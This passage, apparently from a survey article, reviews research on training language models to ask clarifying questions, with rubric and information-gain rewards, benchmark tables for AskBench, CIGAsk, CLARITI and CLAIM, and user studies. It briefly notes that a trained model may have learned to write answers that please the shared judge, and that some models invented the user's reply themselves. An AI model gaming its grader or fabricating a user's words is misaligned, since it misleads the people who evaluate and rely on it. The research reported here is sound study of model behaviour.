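|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the rubric | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
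| Before the last | Asks about all of the items | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

In the chest-pain example, asking only about age receives a reward of 0.8, asking about all four items receives 1.0, and diagnosing immediately receives a penalty of 2.0. The reward therefore gives the model a strong incentive to ask about something relevant, but only a slight incentive to ask about everything.

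Zhao, Fang and Cheng used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on maths and medical questions. The model wrote several responses to each request, and training made those that scored above the average for that request more likely. The researchers then tested the model on 400 incomplete requests, with at most three turns for each.

| Model | Correct answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked again after obtaining everything |
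|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| FATA, a prompt that tells a model to ask first | 49.1% | 50.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |

Better questions probably don't explain the whole improvement. Gemini answered most requests correctly while rarely obtaining every detail, so many of the listed details can't have been essential. The trained model also improved from 65.3% to 93.6% on medical exam questions that were already complete, where it had nothing to ask. It may have become better at answering. It may also have learned to write answers that the judge accepts, since the same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the tests. Two other judges each agreed with that judge on 98% of final answers in a sample of 50 conversations, but the sample covered only incomplete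 requests.

Training the model to imitate example conversations worked less well. It raised accuracy on the incomplete requests to 42.5% but cut the model's score on a test of health conversations from 0.53 to 0.25. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 0.61.

### Measuring the information in a reply

A rubric gives every missing detail the same weight. Information theory offers a way to measure how much a particular reply tells the model. Uncertainty between several possibilities has an entropy of

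H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility and the result is in bits. Suppose, as in the Portugal example, that a travel assistant thinks a group is adults only with probability 0.7 and includes children with probability 0.3. Before it asks, the entropy is

H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

If the traveller says that children are coming, only one possibility remains, so the entropy is 0 and the information gain is 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 bits. With an even split the gain would be 1 bit, and with a split of 99 to 1 only 0.08. Unlike the value-of-information rule, this measure ignores the consequences of a wrong guess, so a question about a trivial preference can gain as many bits as one about a visa requirement.

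Entropy can also mislead when a reply is partial. If the traveller says "my sister might bring her kids" and the probabilities move to 0.5 each, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the gain is −0.12. Yet if children do come, the assistant is now closer to the truth. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this problem by looking at the probability of the correct answer, which is known during training:

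IG = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

They call this counterfactual information gain because the second term describes the same conversation without the user's reply. If the correct itinerary is the one for children, the gain from the partial reply is log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.74 bits. The gain from a definite reply is 1.74 bits if children are coming and 0.51 if they are not. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, these two gains average 0.88 bits, the same as the fall in entropy.

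Their method, CIGAsk, adds this gain to two other rewards:

reward = answer score + 0.3 × IG + bonus

The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer. Information gain (IG), which teaches the model what to ask, is calculated here with natural logarithms and limited to between −0.5 and 2.0. The bonus teaches the model when to ask, using a label that marks each training question as ambiguous or clear. The model receives +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, −0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for answering a clear one directly.

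A frozen copy of the model computes the probabilities, so the standard stays the same during training. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, the average answer score on their main test fell from 79.5% to 60.7%.

That test, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial tables and text, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. One asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" when the data cover both 2018 and 2019. When a prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", the simulated user repeated the request, and the model then gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o simulating the user.

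| Method | Answer score | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| FATA prompt | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct, a prompt that lets the model choose | 48.1% | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation of examples | 58.1% | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 73.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the information gain | 74.4% | 76.3% | 16.7% |
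| Full CIGAsk | 79.5% | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The prompted model asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones, and training reversed this. But the trained model still asked about 26.0% of clear questions, which is a high rate because most questions in PACIFIC are clear. If 160 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, the model asks about 140 of those and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly 60% of the questions it asks about need no clarification. The same method worked much better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues report a single training run for each setting, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

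### Asking for what the user can supply

The simulated users in AskBench and CIGAsk know every missing fact. Someone who reports a software bug, however, may know the error message but not the order in which the program's internal components run. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) builds this limit on users' knowledge into the reward for a model that asks users about their bug reports.

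They first sorted the gaps in 112 vague reports into six kinds, such as missing error information or missing steps to reproduce the fault. Then they removed different kinds of information from complete reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the resulting reports. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on complete reports. They estimated how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, which average its contribution over different combinations of the others. Error information had the largest weight (0.34), and external references, such as links to documentation, had the smallest (0.07). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact order is tentative.

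The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

reward = ¼ × (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

- "New" is the share of questions that the report does not already answer.
- "Varied" is the share that do not resemble each other or the questions asked about other reports.
- "Answerable" is the share whose answers appear in the original, complete report.
- "Relevant" is the average weight of the information requested.

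The judge applies these checks in order and stops when a set of questions fails one. Without this order, a question that the vague report already answers would count as answerable. Since every score is a share or an average, adding a weak question lowers the reward, which probably explains why the trained model asks so few questions.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 further reports. The resulting model, CLARITI, asks all its questions at once, and a separate agent writes the code. GPT-5 simulates the user.

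| Who asks the questions | Bugs fixed (250 reports) | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 are effectively tied, with a difference of three bugs, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. According to the paper, CLARITI reaches 88% of the success rate achieved with complete reports. It closes 75% of the gap between the success rate without questions and the rate with complete reports. CLARITI asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

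Only 37.3% of the trained model's questions were answerable, about the same as for GPT-5, so a user would still be unable to answer most of them. When the model was trained without the answerability score, its success rate fell to 24.4%, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions actively do harm. That conclusion is uncertain, because the share of answerable questions fell only to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano fixed 29.6% of the bugs with a similar share (33.9%). Some other change in the questions may explain the lower success rate.

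### When an instruction or a threshold is enough

Most developers who use a commercial model can't retrain it like this, but they can instruct it to ask questions. The FATA prompt did fairly well on AskBench, where every request was missing information. On PACIFIC, it made the model ask every time, and the answers were worse than when the model never asked. An instruction therefore suits applications where nearly every request lacks something, or where the developer can name the fact to check for, such as a traveller's nationality. Stronger models also benefit more from an instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, completed far more of SWE-Clar's freelance projects when it could question the client and was instructed to do so.

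A developer can also set a threshold on uncertainty. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has five different models answer a request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. It flags the request if the entropy is at least 0.45, using natural logarithms. The entropy is 0.50 when four models agree and one does not, so any disagreement is enough to flag the request. Another model separately judges whether the request is complete. The two verdicts conflicted for 52% of the training requests, and a further call settles these conflicts. The pipeline tries three questions, simulates a reply to each, and keeps the question whose simulated reply leads to the most agreement among the five models' answers.

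The pipeline is mainly meant to produce about 10,000 examples for training Llama 3.1 8B, and the trained model is called CLAIM. The researchers also tested the pipeline without training the model. The table shows how often each method correctly decided whether to ask a question, on three sets of requests. The first row is calculated from the share of requests that needed a question.

| Method | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
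|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9% | 84.3% | 57.8% |
| Pipeline without training | 72.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| CLAIM | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

The untrained pipeline, which takes up to 25 model calls for a request that needs a question, was no better overall than Qwen3-32B alone. Training improved the small model considerably. On IN3, though, a program that always asked a question would have outscored all of them, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can judge when to ask.

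A threshold is most useful for short factual requests, where a program can easily compare the answers, and for finding gaps before an application is released. It can't detect a gap that all the models fill in the same way, but using different models makes this less likely. On IN3, the five models disagreed on 73% of requests, compared with 34% for repeated answers from a single model.

### What the rewards fail to teach

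A model can learn when not to ask only from requests that need no question. All the training requests in AskBench had something wrong with them, and the trained models asked too much when nothing was missing. Qwen2.5 7B responded directly to every clear task from IN3 before training, but to only 62.5% of them afterwards. The reported rates suggest that there were eight such tasks, so the size of the change is uncertain. Zhao, Fang and Cheng trained a second version to correct false claims in a request, and it asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of the conversations on its own test. CIGAsk includes clear requests and penalises questions about them, which seems the better design, although its Qwen model still asked too often.

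None of the three rewards penalises a question that the model could have answered by opening a file. CLARITI's check for new questions uses only the bug report. About 16% of its questions concern versions and settings, some of which might be recorded in the project. This could matter a good deal, because Liu and colleagues found that programmers' projects already contained many of the requirements the programmers later spelled out. One possible remedy is to let a copy of the agent search the project first and treat any question it can answer as redundant.

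Training can also fit a model too closely to the simulated user it practises on. In CIGAsk, GPT-4o plays the user. It is given what the user meant, reveals one fact at a time and keeps each reply under 20 words. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 7B, results barely changed. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%. In eight conversations checked by hand, this smaller simulator gave a reply consistent with the user's intention only once, so good questions often went unrewarded. Zhang, Knox and Choi used one simulator for training and another for testing. This guards against learning habits specific to one simulator, but not habits that simulators share.

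A model may also ask a good question and then make poor use of the reply. The 3-billion-parameter CIGAsk model asked about as often when trained without the information-gain bonus, but its answers after asking scored close to zero, compared with 63.3% with the bonus. Some models trained without the bonus wrote the user's reply themselves and continued. CLARITI's results can't show whether one model would both ask well and use the reply, because one model asks the questions and another writes the code.

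### Other tasks and human users

The gains carry over to similar tasks. After training on maths and medicine, the AskBench model's accuracy on incomplete graduate-level science questions rose from 9.0% to 46.3%, and it also improved on the maths problems in QuestBench. CLARITI was tested on different software projects from those it was trained on. But both models were tested on tasks much like their training tasks, with exam questions for the AskBench model and bug reports for CLARITI.

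The claim that CIGAsk transfers across datasets mostly means that the same method worked after the researchers retrained the model on each one. When they gave the model trained on PACIFIC two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not seen, its answers were as good as the original model's, and it asked clarifying questions on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. Li, Wu and Meng regard these low rates as suitably cautious. But the second set is NQ-Open, and Zhang, Knox and Choi report that annotators judged about 56% of its questions ambiguous. The model may therefore be failing to detect ambiguity outside financial tables.

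Narrow training data can make this worse. When Yang, Zhao and Dou trained a model only on IN3's examples, it decided correctly 89.8% of the time on IN3 but 56.0% on CLAMBER, hardly better than chance. All the trained models in this section have 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the leading commercial models would gain.

The evidence from people is more limited. Yang, Zhao and Dou had experts and ordinary users compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models. CLAIM won more often than it lost against most of them, with more ties against the larger models. The participants judged questions about other people's requests and did not have to answer any themselves.

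Wu and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which 201 paid online workers wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those with an assistant trained in the ordinary way. The time saved suggests that the questions were worth the effort of answering. Satisfaction is harder to interpret, because people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who had answered an assistant's questions were also more satisfied, and they accepted more of its faulty responses.
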